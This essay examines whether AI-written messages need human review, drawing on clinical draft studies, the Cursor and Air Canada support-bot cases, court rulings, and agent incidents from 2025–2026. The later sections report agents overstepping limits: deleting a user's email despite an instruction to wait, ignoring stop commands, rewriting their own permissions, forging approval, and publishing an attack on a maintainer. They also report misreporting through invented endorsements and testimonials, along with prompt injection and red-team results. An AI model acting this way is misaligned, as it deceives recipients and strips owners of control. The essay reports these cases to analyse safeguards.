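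Hu and colleagues found no strong evidence that AI drafts save time. In two live trials, the time clinicians took to reply did not change significantly, and in one of them reading time went up. Yet in surveys, clinicians reported less mental strain and exhaustion. Both findings may be right, because a draft can make replying feel easier without making it faster.

A later review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports similar findings. Adoption was low, drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent, and time savings were inconsistent. The two reviews share four authors and cover many of the same trials, so the later one is more an update than an independent confirmation.

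The reviews support the findings on use and time fairly well, at least for American hospitals and the models of 2023 to 2025, but they offer much less support for any particular catch rate. None of the 23 studies in the 2025 review planted errors to see whether clinicians would find them, and none involved patients who had received AI-drafted replies in a live trial. Biro's estimate of one third therefore has little corroboration, and nobody in those studies learned whether the errors that got through had hurt anyone.

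### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure of danger

Researchers often use the amount of editing as a sign of a draft's quality. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated that amount without asking anyone to edit. They collected about 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from a rural American hospital system and used nearly all of them for training. They tested three small models on several hundred messages and three larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 100 partly synthetic messages.

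Their method compares a draft with the reply that a clinician wrote to the same message. Call the matching content M, the content the clinician would have to add A, and the content the clinician would have to delete D. Then:

- precision P = M / (M + D), the share of the draft that the clinician would keep
- recall R = M / (M + A), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains
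- edit-F1 = 2PR / (P + R), a combined score from 0 (nothing usable) to 1 (no editing needed)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences, including two of the four the clinician wanted to send. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and the combined score is about 0.29. The draft covers half of the intended reply, but the clinician has to delete eight sentences.

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing. When they treated one clinician's reply as a draft for a colleague, it scored 0.24. The best models' drafts were thus about as useful as another clinician's, and much of the editing would reflect personal judgement and style. Heavy editing therefore doesn't prove that a draft was dangerous, and Biro's physicians showed that dangerous drafts can go out with few edits or none.

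The small models asked about symptoms far less often than clinicians did, a difference that bears on safety. Without special instructions or training, they asked in only 2% of drafts, while clinicians asked in 36% of their replies. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, against 34% for clinicians. They tended to explain what was wrong where a clinician would often have asked for more information. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because nothing in a confident explanation shows that a question is missing. After Seegmiller and colleagues trained the small models on the themes found in clinicians' replies, the gap narrowed, and the models asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

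### Better drafts with errors still in them

Drafts have improved as models have gained access to fuller records. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, compared Epic's drafts with those of two systems the clinic manages itself. The clinic's systems search the hospital's health record and a radiation oncology database for relevant facts, then pass these to GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the reply. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had written each draft, rated the drafts for 51 real messages that called for clinical judgement.

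The reviewers thought about 70% of the drafts from the clinic's own systems needed no editing, against about 28% of Epic's. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the clinic's systems averaged 4.27 and 4.39 and Epic's averaged 2.95. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the records, since the systems also differed in their models and instructions. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

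Some errors remained, and a hurried reader could easily miss them. All three systems advised one man with prostate cancer to repeat a blood test every six months, which was unsuitable for him. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned a medicine that was not in a patient's chart, and told another patient to fast before a prostate test. *Editing with AI* (2025) reports a similar mistake in AI answers for cataract patients in India. The doctors who edited the answers found most of them accurate, but some gave fasting instructions for general anaesthesia to patients who were having local anaesthesia.

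Advice like this is right for many patients but wrong for the one who asked. The shared mistake about the blood test also suggests that a hospital can't rely on comparing the output of several models, since they may all give the same wrong answer. The human raters agreed poorly on correctness, with an average kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.61 for empathy, although their scores often differed by only one point. Cao and colleagues did not count clinical errors systematically, so their results don't provide an error rate. They still consider human review necessary before a reply is sent.

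Clinicians decide that a draft needs no edits after reading it with the chart at hand, so the share of such drafts doesn't show how many a hospital could safely send unread. If 70% of drafts need no change, a clinician still has to read them all to find the other 30%, and will probably come to see more and more of that reading as pointless.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 drafts were as risky as the GPT-4 drafts that the Boston oncologists assessed. About 77 would threaten severe harm or death if sent unread. If clinicians used every draft as a starting point and caught one third of the dangerous ones, as Biro's physicians did with the planted errors, about 51 would still reach patients. These figures can't be used as a forecast for a hospital today, because both rates come from small simulations, models have improved and clinicians discard most drafts. Still, on these figures, removing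 the reviewer would let through about 26 more dangerous replies per thousand, though a clinician's approval would not guarantee that a reply is safe.

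## Support replies that invented company policy: Cursor and Air Canada

The clinicians in the hospital trials could stop a bad draft, but companies that automate customer support often send replies in their own name as soon as the software writes them, with nobody checking first. Two such replies, one from the software company Cursor and one from Air Canada, have become standard examples because each cited a rule the company did not have.

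### Cursor's one-device rule

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by the startup Anysphere. Programmers often use it on several machines, and in the spring of 2025 some found that logging in on one logged them out of another. After about a week, users complained in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a thread on Cursor's forum. One user there traced the fault to a recent version, in which a single login opened more than ten sessions and pushed out the older ones.

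A Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven wrote to Cursor's support address about the logouts. A reply from "Sam" described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription" (Fisher, 2025, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*). Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such rule.

BrokenToasterOven posted the answer on Reddit, where other users took it as official and announced that they were cancelling. One user ran ten machines and did not want to pay for ten subscriptions. Three hours after the post, the company replied that no such policy existed and that a "front-line AI support bot" had given a wrong answer. It was also investigating whether a recent change to session security had caused the logouts. The reply was quick for customer support, but the story was already spreading widely.

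Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported a wave of cancellations that week, though nobody has published a number. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then apologised again on the forum Hacker News. Truell said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies in email support, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which draws on a report in The Register. eWeek wrote that Cursor had refunded "affected users", so it is unclear how many people got money back. Cursor also fixed the fault, apparently a race condition (an error that depends on which process finishes first) on slow connections.

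Sam's email would have done little damage if it had been a single mistake, but the bot gave the invented rule to "several customers", according to a New York Times report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. If the bot had instead told one customer that a subscription covered one device, another that it covered five, and a third that the logouts came from a bad cable, they would have suspected it as soon as they compared answers. Customers who all receive the same answer have good reason to think it is policy, so comparing answers makes them more confident in the error.

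The software fault also made a repeated error more likely, because it led many customers to ask support the same question in the same week, probably before anyone had written down the answer. A bot that works from stored records is least reliable then, since the questions concentrate on the one subject the records don't cover. AI21's old exception for one-to-one conversations would have allowed Sam's emails, but a customer later posted one publicly.

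A repeated error is at least easier to fix than a series of different ones, because a single public denial can correct it for nearly everyone.

### What a reader would have needed to know

A support employee reading Sam's draft would have needed to know that no rule limited a subscription to one device. This was easy to get wrong, because Cursor's real practice was close to the invented rule. In the forum thread about the logouts, someone who presumably worked for the company, since they wrote of "changes we made", blamed the logouts on unintended side effects of those changes. The same person also told users that they could use Cursor on only one machine at a time. In v-machine's thread *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, people answered that a customer could install Cursor on two or three computers, but that using one account on several of them at once might look like misuse.

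Cursor thus distinguished between having several machines and using them at the same time, but Sam's email left out that distinction. An employee who knew the practice only roughly could easily have approved the email as a slightly clumsy description of it. Forum users who read a plain warning against simultaneous use were just as angry about the new "rule", so people could cause much of this confusion without a bot.

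The reader would also have needed to know why customers were losing their sessions. The engineers who had changed the session handling were best placed to find out, but a support employee might have guessed after reading the same complaint six times in a morning. A bot that answers each email separately can't detect that pattern unless someone builds a way to count complaints. Splitting the mail among ten reviewers removes some of the employee's advantage, since each reviewer sees fewer of the complaints.

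A reviewer who did not know what was causing the logouts could still have stopped the email by refusing to approve any policy statement they could not find in writing. Software can enforce part of this rule by requiring each reply to cite a stored document. Neither check would have explained the logouts, but an honest "we are looking into it" would have angered far fewer people than the invented policy did.

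Cursor's published remedy was to label AI-written replies. A label corrects the false impression that Sam was a person, which was a large part of the complaint. It does less about the false rule, because a customer who knows that a machine wrote the email still can't look up a company's internal policy. Cursor did not give up on automation after the episode. *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Truell said in December 2025 that the company had automated roughly 80% of its employees' own support tickets. Automation is safer there because an employee who gets an odd answer can ask a colleague.

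### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Cursor's customers could cancel, and none of the reports mentions a lawsuit. Air Canada customer Jake Moffatt, however, had already paid for two flights. On November 11, 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no such claims after travel.

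Moffatt also phoned the airline. An employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the discount on November 17. The following February, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent in a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the issue so that the airline could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

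Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

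Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a claimant must show that:

- the company owed them a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the claimant reasonably relied on it
- this reliance caused a loss

Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. When the airline objected that Moffatt could have followed the link, Rivers replied that customers need not check one part of a website against another and had no reason to trust the page more than the chatbot. Moffatt lost money by paying the full fare, and would not have flown at short notice at that price.

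Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages gave Moffatt roughly the discount that the chatbot had described. A person wrote the decision, but it still contains two $10 addition errors, and by its own figures the damages should have been $20 higher. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36, and the parts of the discounted outbound fare add up to $464.23 rather than $474.23.

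Lawyers often cite the case, although it carries little formal weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Five days after the ruling, the legal academic Hedley (2024) sent fellow specialists an email titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, which called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, relying on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without giving the tribunal the text. Low, replying to Hedley, wondered what those terms were and whether they would hold against a consumer. Another company with clearer terms might do better.

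The case has two further limits as a guide to whether automated replies need review. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the false answer, which commentators often call a hallucination, could equally have been a scripted sentence that nobody had updated. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care without explaining what such care would have involved, so the decision does not establish whether testing, automated checks or a human reader would have been enough. Almost any check would have caught this error, because the correct rule was one click away.

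The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling illustrates the general rule that a company is responsible for what its automated system tells customers, whether or not anyone at the company read it first.

### German courts in 2026

A higher court has since applied that rule to a chatbot in much more detail. The two managing directors of Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On April 3, 2025, the chatbot on the company's website was asked three questions about whether they were medical specialists. It answered yes each time and gave them three different titles. Neither doctor had completed the specialist training, and two of the three titles do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued,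 and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled entirely in the association's favour.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, with no human deciding any particular answer. It added that the chatbot drew only on the company's own web texts, which were correct. The judges were willing to assume that nobody had controlled the individual answers, but they still treated them as the company's own commercial conduct, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could steer it. Aesthetify had shown that it could after the association's first letter, when it had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally if a question contained the German word for a specialist, and with a filter that removed the word from its replies. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the court rejected much the same "third party" argument as the tribunal in Canada.

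The judges also thought Aesthetify would have been liable even if the law had required carelessness. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have expected the question, foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer, and dealt with the problem before launch. This standard is more specific than anything in *Moffatt*. It requires someone to think of the likely questions and test them, but not to read every message. By the same reasoning, the kitchenware shop should test questions about worn seals before it connects a bot to its mailbox. The court left open whether a company is also liable for false replies that a user provokes with leading questions.

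Aesthetify's last defence was that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The court found no evidence for this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted such answers. The company must now stop making the false claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026, and an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice was open.

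In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and that Google did not correct them after a cease-and-desist letter. Google, too, argued unsuccessfully that users know about the risk of errors. This case goes beyond customer support because the injured publishers had not asked Google anything, so they could not have protected themselves by checking the answer.

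American law is less settled. LTL LED is suing Google for over $100 million, alleging that an AI tool made up a statement about the company and that customers then cancelled contracts. According to Quinn Emanuel, a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, so it was still at an early stage.

### Contracts that no person read

A false statement in an automated message can lead to damages. If the message is an offer and the customer accepts it, the company may also have to deliver what it promised. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents", programs that start or answer transactions without review by an individual, to form a contract even if nobody knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents a court from refusing to recognise a contract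 solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the party concerned.

Under these statutes, if the kitchenware shop's bot offers the customer a new cooker at half price and she accepts, the shop cannot get out of the sale merely because no employee saw the email. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the words of an automated email amount to an offer.

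In many legal systems, a customer can't hold a company to a contract if the customer knew the company was seriously mistaken about its terms. A customer offered a $200 cooker for $2 probably suspects an error. The rule is harder to apply when programs act for both sides and nobody reads the messages.

Singapore's courts faced that problem in a dispute between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a firm that traded on it using an automated program. According to Asia Law Network, the program made trades at about 250 times the normal market rate, and Quoine later reversed them without B2C2's consent. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were based on an obvious mistake.

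In a passage reproduced in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen*, the trial judge reasoned that the relevant knowledge is that of the programmer when writing the trading program, not that of the person who switches it on. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of four judges kept the focus on the programmer but extended the period. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a contract can fail under this test if the programmer foresaw, or should have foreseen, that the other party would be mistaken and designed the program to exploit this. It can also fail if the programmer or user learned of the mistake later, but before the contract was made, and let the program keep running to exploit it. B2C2's programmer had done neither, so Quoine was liable.

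The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed a court to set a contract aside if a reasonable person would have found the mistake obvious. The court would then consider what somebody reading the trade would have noticed, even though nobody had reviewed it. The majority's approach is harder on a company that lets software trade without review, because the company cannot rely on a check that it chose not to make.

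It is uncertain how far *Quoine* applies to language models. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that the judges were dealing with deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Nobody decides in advance how a language model will answer a particular email. A court would have to choose between the provider that trained the model and the deployer that wrote its instructions, and neither may have thought about the offer in question.

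### Whether liability makes review unnecessary

If companies pay for their systems' false statements, requiring them to review every message as well may seem pointless. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the ruling against Google as "the accountability we need". One could go further and argue that automated replies need no regulation beyond liability. A company that pays for its errors will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and it knows its own business better than a lawmaker does. For Aesthetify, the cheapest way was an instruction and a filter. A law requiring an employee to approve each reply would have cost the company far more, and a tired employee might still have missed the false titles. Market pressure also pushes companies to fix errors, as when Cursor changed its practice within days without a court's involvement.

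For answers about delivery dates and opening hours, I find little to say against this argument.

It is weaker where customers rarely file claims. Moffatt waited fifteen months for $812.02 and had to argue the case without a lawyer. Many people would have given up after the first refusal.

Suppose an employee takes a minute to check each reply, at a cost of 50 cents. Checking 1,600 replies then costs $800, about what Moffatt won. If every misled customer claimed that much, review would pay for itself by stopping one error in every 1,600 replies. If only one misled customer in fifty claimed, review would have to stop one error in every 32 replies to break even. A company that considered only its legal bills would therefore tolerate about fifty times as many errors before hiring a reviewer.

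Bad publicity narrows the gap, but more in some cases than in others. Cursor's customers were programmers who discussed the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, and they were complaining about a restriction. False reassurance about a worn seal would not cause such an outcry. Some false answers save the company money. If a bot wrongly tells customers that they have missed the deadline for a refund, most will believe it, and the company keeps the money unless somebody checks.

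Liability also comes only after the harm. Compensation can make up for an overpriced ticket fairly well, but it cannot undo a scald. The case for requiring a person to review a reply before the company sends it is therefore strongest where an error could cause serious injury and the customer cannot spot it, provided the reviewer knows enough to catch it.

The care the Hamm judges described, in which a company tests its bot on the questions it can predict, falls between full review and liability alone. Such testing takes much less work than reading every reply, and it would have caught the false specialist titles. It would have helped Cursor less, because Cursor's bot failed on a question about a fault that had appeared only days before.

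## Agents that send, delete and publish on their own: cases from 2025 and 2026

The bots at Cursor and Air Canada answered customers' questions. An AI agent can also choose whom to write to, and it can delete files, publish text or place orders to reach a goal someone gave it. A reviewer therefore also has to decide whether an action should happen at all, since even an email without mistakes may be one that shouldn't be sent.

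### Three hundred emails from the AI Village

In the AI Village, a public experiment, AI agents pursue open-ended goals on the real internet. Each has its own computer and an email account, and they share a group chat. The non-profit Sage started the project in April 2025 by giving four agents the goal of raising money for charity, according to the software developer Willison (2025) in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. Sage has often changed the goal since.

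One later goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits, and the village's four Claude agents began emailing charities about it. For another goal, they made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky's account on the project's own website, reports that the four agents attempted about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

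Many of the errors came from one misreading. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it sent two refusals, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 treated the polite refusal as a sign that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and it called this "social proof" in a message to the group chat. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 eventually claimed that Heifer was deploying it worldwide, although the agent's memory file still recorded the refusal.

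Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning, but that hardly matters to a charity deciding whether to trust the tool. Unlike Cursor's bot, the Claude agents produced a different falsehood each time, so no single denial could have corrected them all. A reviewer who saw only one email would have had no reason to doubt it, but one who had read Heifer's two replies could have caught nearly all the claims about Heifer.

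The emails about the puzzle game mostly started out accurate but became false after five to ten messages. Haiku 4.5 eventually claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented testimonials from teachers. An operator who checked only the first five emails would have missed the false ones that followed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails, and GPT-5 wrote seven with the same kinds of invention as the Claude agents, but seven emails per model are too few to rank them.

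Reading all 300 emails at a minute each would have taken only five hours over two weeks. A reviewer could not have verified a testimonial in that minute, but could have asked where it came from.

### Thank-you letters to strangers

On December 22, 2025, the operators asked ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) is the project's page about that week. A Claude model wrote the page's narrative, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, so its totals are approximate.

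The agents soon settled on thank-you emails, mainly to software developers and educators. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent eleven and Haiku 4.5 sent twenty-four. By Christmas Day, the total had reached 157 acts, according to the narrative. The agents verified each one by checking that Gmail displayed its "Message sent" notice and that the email appeared in the Sent folder. These checks could confirm that an email had been sent, but not whether the recipient was glad to get it. The narrative mentions one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business in Canada.

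One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. Willison reconstructed the sequence from the village's public logs. Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. It entered the address, a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, then clicked Send about six minutes after first reporting that it had found the address. For part of that time the email was an unsent draft in Gmail, where a person could have deleted it, but the process didn't require anyone to review it.

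Pike did not complain of any factual error, and the email had a model's name at the bottom and a notice that the recipient was dealing with an AI system. It would have passed a check for accuracy and disclosure. Pike was still furious, and wrote publicly that the companies behind such machines were ruining the planet and society while having the machines thank him for simple software. Two other programmers also objected in replies to the village. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote only "Stop," and Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

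Willison argues that Tekofsky's earlier account missed the point by focusing on errors, which anyone should expect from such agents. Willison objects to letting the agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, because only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the village, replied that the project exists to learn how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which requires contact with the real world. Binksmith also thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time.

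That is probably true of each individual email, as it is of most spam. But requiring approval before the agents first contacted a stranger would have left them free to do nearly everything else Binksmith wanted to study. The recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas the customer who writes to a kitchenware shop at least expects an answer.

On December 26, the operators added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited emails, and told them in the chat to write only to people who had contacted them first. The agents then began preparing code contributions as their next act of kindness, so the operators also ruled out code proposals and comments on the code-sharing site GitHub. Binksmith conceded that the operators should probably have changed the prompt when the agents first started emailing charities.

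The agents stopped their campaigns immediately, according to AI Digest. They built a prototype website where people could ask for help, then requested permission to launch it, but had not received it by the end of the day. This is mildly encouraging, but it covers only one afternoon, when the instruction was recent and the operators were watching.

### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent can also act against an instruction it received earlier. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was tidying her email with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and other tools. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent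 deleted hundreds of emails without waiting for her approval.

Yue had tried the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, and it had worked. She attributes the difference to the size of the real inbox, which she says triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long session, the user's instructions, the emails and the record of the agent's steps fill this window. The software then compacts the older text by replacing it with a shorter summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction to get approval, the model no longer has it.

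The test inbox was too small to fill the agent's context window, so weeks of good results did not show what would happen when the window filled. Anyone who plans to give an agent more freedom in stages faces the same difficulty, because the agent may do well at one stage without having encountered the conditions of the next.

Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and told the agent to stop, but she could not stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted OpenClaw and ended its processes there. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the agent as ignoring several stop commands. In Baum and Laux's terms, Yue's gate had become a switch without warning, and she could not reach it in time.

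It is unclear whether compaction caused the deletions. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), when Yue asked the agent if it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This suggests the instruction had not been lost, but the evidence is weak because her question had just restated the rule, and a model can produce a suitable apology whether or not the original instruction is still in its context window. The rule failed either way, because it was lost or because the model acted against it.

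Afterwards the agent recorded a new rule in its memory that it must present a plan and get explicit approval before acting. OpenClaw makes some stored rules more durable than a chat message. According to *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, OpenClaw inserts the agent's operating instructions and several other files into the context at every turn, so compaction doesn't remove them. It also prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. But the agent can edit all these files, including its operating instructions.

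### Rules in a prompt and limits in the software

Yue's rule would have been safer as a setting in the mail account. If the account lets an agent read messages but not delete them, the mail server rejects every attempt to delete, whatever the model's context contains. Shapira and colleagues give the example of an owner who grants an agent read-only access to a calendar. With read-only access to email, the agent could still have listed its suggestions, and Yue would have done the deleting.

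The AI Village's rule about strangers could also be a setting. A mail server can check whether each recipient has already written to the account and hold back the message if not. With this filter, the kitchenware shop could let its agent answer customers on its own while an employee approves all other messages.

Limits of this kind still apply if a summary omits them, but a limit on one account helps only if the agent has no other way to get the same result. Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts. He then noted that the agents had unrestricted use of a computer, so only an instruction would stop them from using a browser to register for free webmail.

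Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected several user reports of agents that found another route:

- An agent that could not delete files by one method deleted them by another.
- An agent that had lost its access to the chat service Discord took over a second agent's account and went on posting.
- A Gemini agent edited a configuration file to change its own permission from reading to writing.

In the Gemini case, the permission was a line of text that the agent could rewrite, so it was little better than a rule in a prompt. The person in charge has to keep the limit somewhere the agent cannot change it.

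An agent can fake approval. In another report, Claude generated a message authorising it to put a website live, published the site, and then attributed the message to the user. If approval is just text in a conversation that the agent can also write to, the software cannot reliably identify who wrote it. A button that works only with the user's own login avoids this problem.

Permissions are also crude. A user can forbid all deletion, but can't set a permission that means "delete whatever I wouldn't miss". In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues contrast conventional software, which draws a sharp line between permitted and forbidden actions, with agents, which people authorize in ordinary language that is ambiguous and depends on context. A user can't safely forbid or allow some actions outright, so someone has to judge them one at a time, and too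 many of these requests cause approval fatigue.

### The attack on a code maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Willison (2026) writes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

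Matplotlib requires a maintainer to review and approve each change, so the rejected code affected nobody. The agent could publish the blog post, which did the damage, without anyone's approval. An agent with several tools may face a strict check on one and none on the others.

It is hard to establish how far the agent acted on its own. Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, reproduces Shambaugh's account that an agent of unknown ownership autonomously wrote and published the piece to shame him into accepting its code. A reader commented there that nobody could know this without seeing the prompt. The operator later came forward anonymously and shared the agent's standing instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude from them that the operator had not designed the agent to behave this way. That makes an accident more likely, but the operator, who supplied the instructions, had the most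 reason to prefer that explanation.

The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, according to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki. The agent ran on an isolated machine under its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator left it running for six days after the attack appeared and did not explain why.

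Moffatt could sue the airline, but Shambaugh had no contract with anyone and for some time did not know whom to complain to. A provider's usage policy gives little protection here, because each company saw only part of the agent's activity.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that Ars Technica's article on the affair attributed quotations to him that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guesses that the journalists asked a chatbot for quotes and it made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Checking the blog would have shown that they weren't there.

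### An event in Manchester

Some agents worked with people nominally in charge. OpenClaw Manchester (2026) advertised a free meetup at a Manchester hotel on April 1, 2026, "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell, an OpenClaw agent". Gaskell sent a Semafor reporter a pitch describing a team of seven agents and three human overseers. The reporter asked whether it had offered the same "exclusive" to other journalists, and it had. A public relations officer who did that would soon lose those reporters' trust.

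The Guardian reported that Gaskell also contacted about two dozen possible sponsors, falsely implied that the newspaper would cover the event, and tried to arrange £1,426.20 of catering. About 50 people came. The three overseers evidently did not stop the false claims before they went out. The catering failed because the agent had no means of paying for it, so nobody had to notice the order or remember a rule about it. But the agent had its own email address and could send sponsors whatever it wrote.

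### Orders from outsiders

An agent that reads its owner's mail also reads text from anyone who knows the address. Its model receives the owner's instructions and the incoming email together as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this with text that the model treats as an instruction. A customer who asks the kitchenware shop for a refund is making an ordinary request, but a sender whose email tells the agent to pass on other customers' details is trying to use the agent's access for themselves.

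A system that only drafts replies limits the damage, since the employee who approves the draft would probably notice something odd. An agent with more tools may carry out an outsider's instruction before it writes any reply. Checking outgoing text is then not enough, and the agent must either need approval for the action or be unable to take it.

Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when outsiders can talk to an agent. In February 2026 they set up OpenClaw agents on isolated machines, with email accounts, a chat server and free use of the command line. Twenty AI researchers were invited to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents, which used either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, answered routine mail on their own and passed suspicious messages to their owners. Shapira and colleagues reported eleven cases in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive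 information or carried out destructive commands.

In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told it a secret, a made-up password, and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After some pressure, it offered to reset its local email program entirely, which it called the "nuclear" option. It twice asked the researcher to confirm, received approval both times, and reset the program. The agent lost access to its mail, and it had not reliably checked that the secret was gone.

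This agent asked for approval twice and waited for it, but it asked someone other than the owner of the email account. The owner had no chance to refuse. An approval step therefore has to specify who may approve, and the software has to check that person's identity, because a name on a message is easy to copy.

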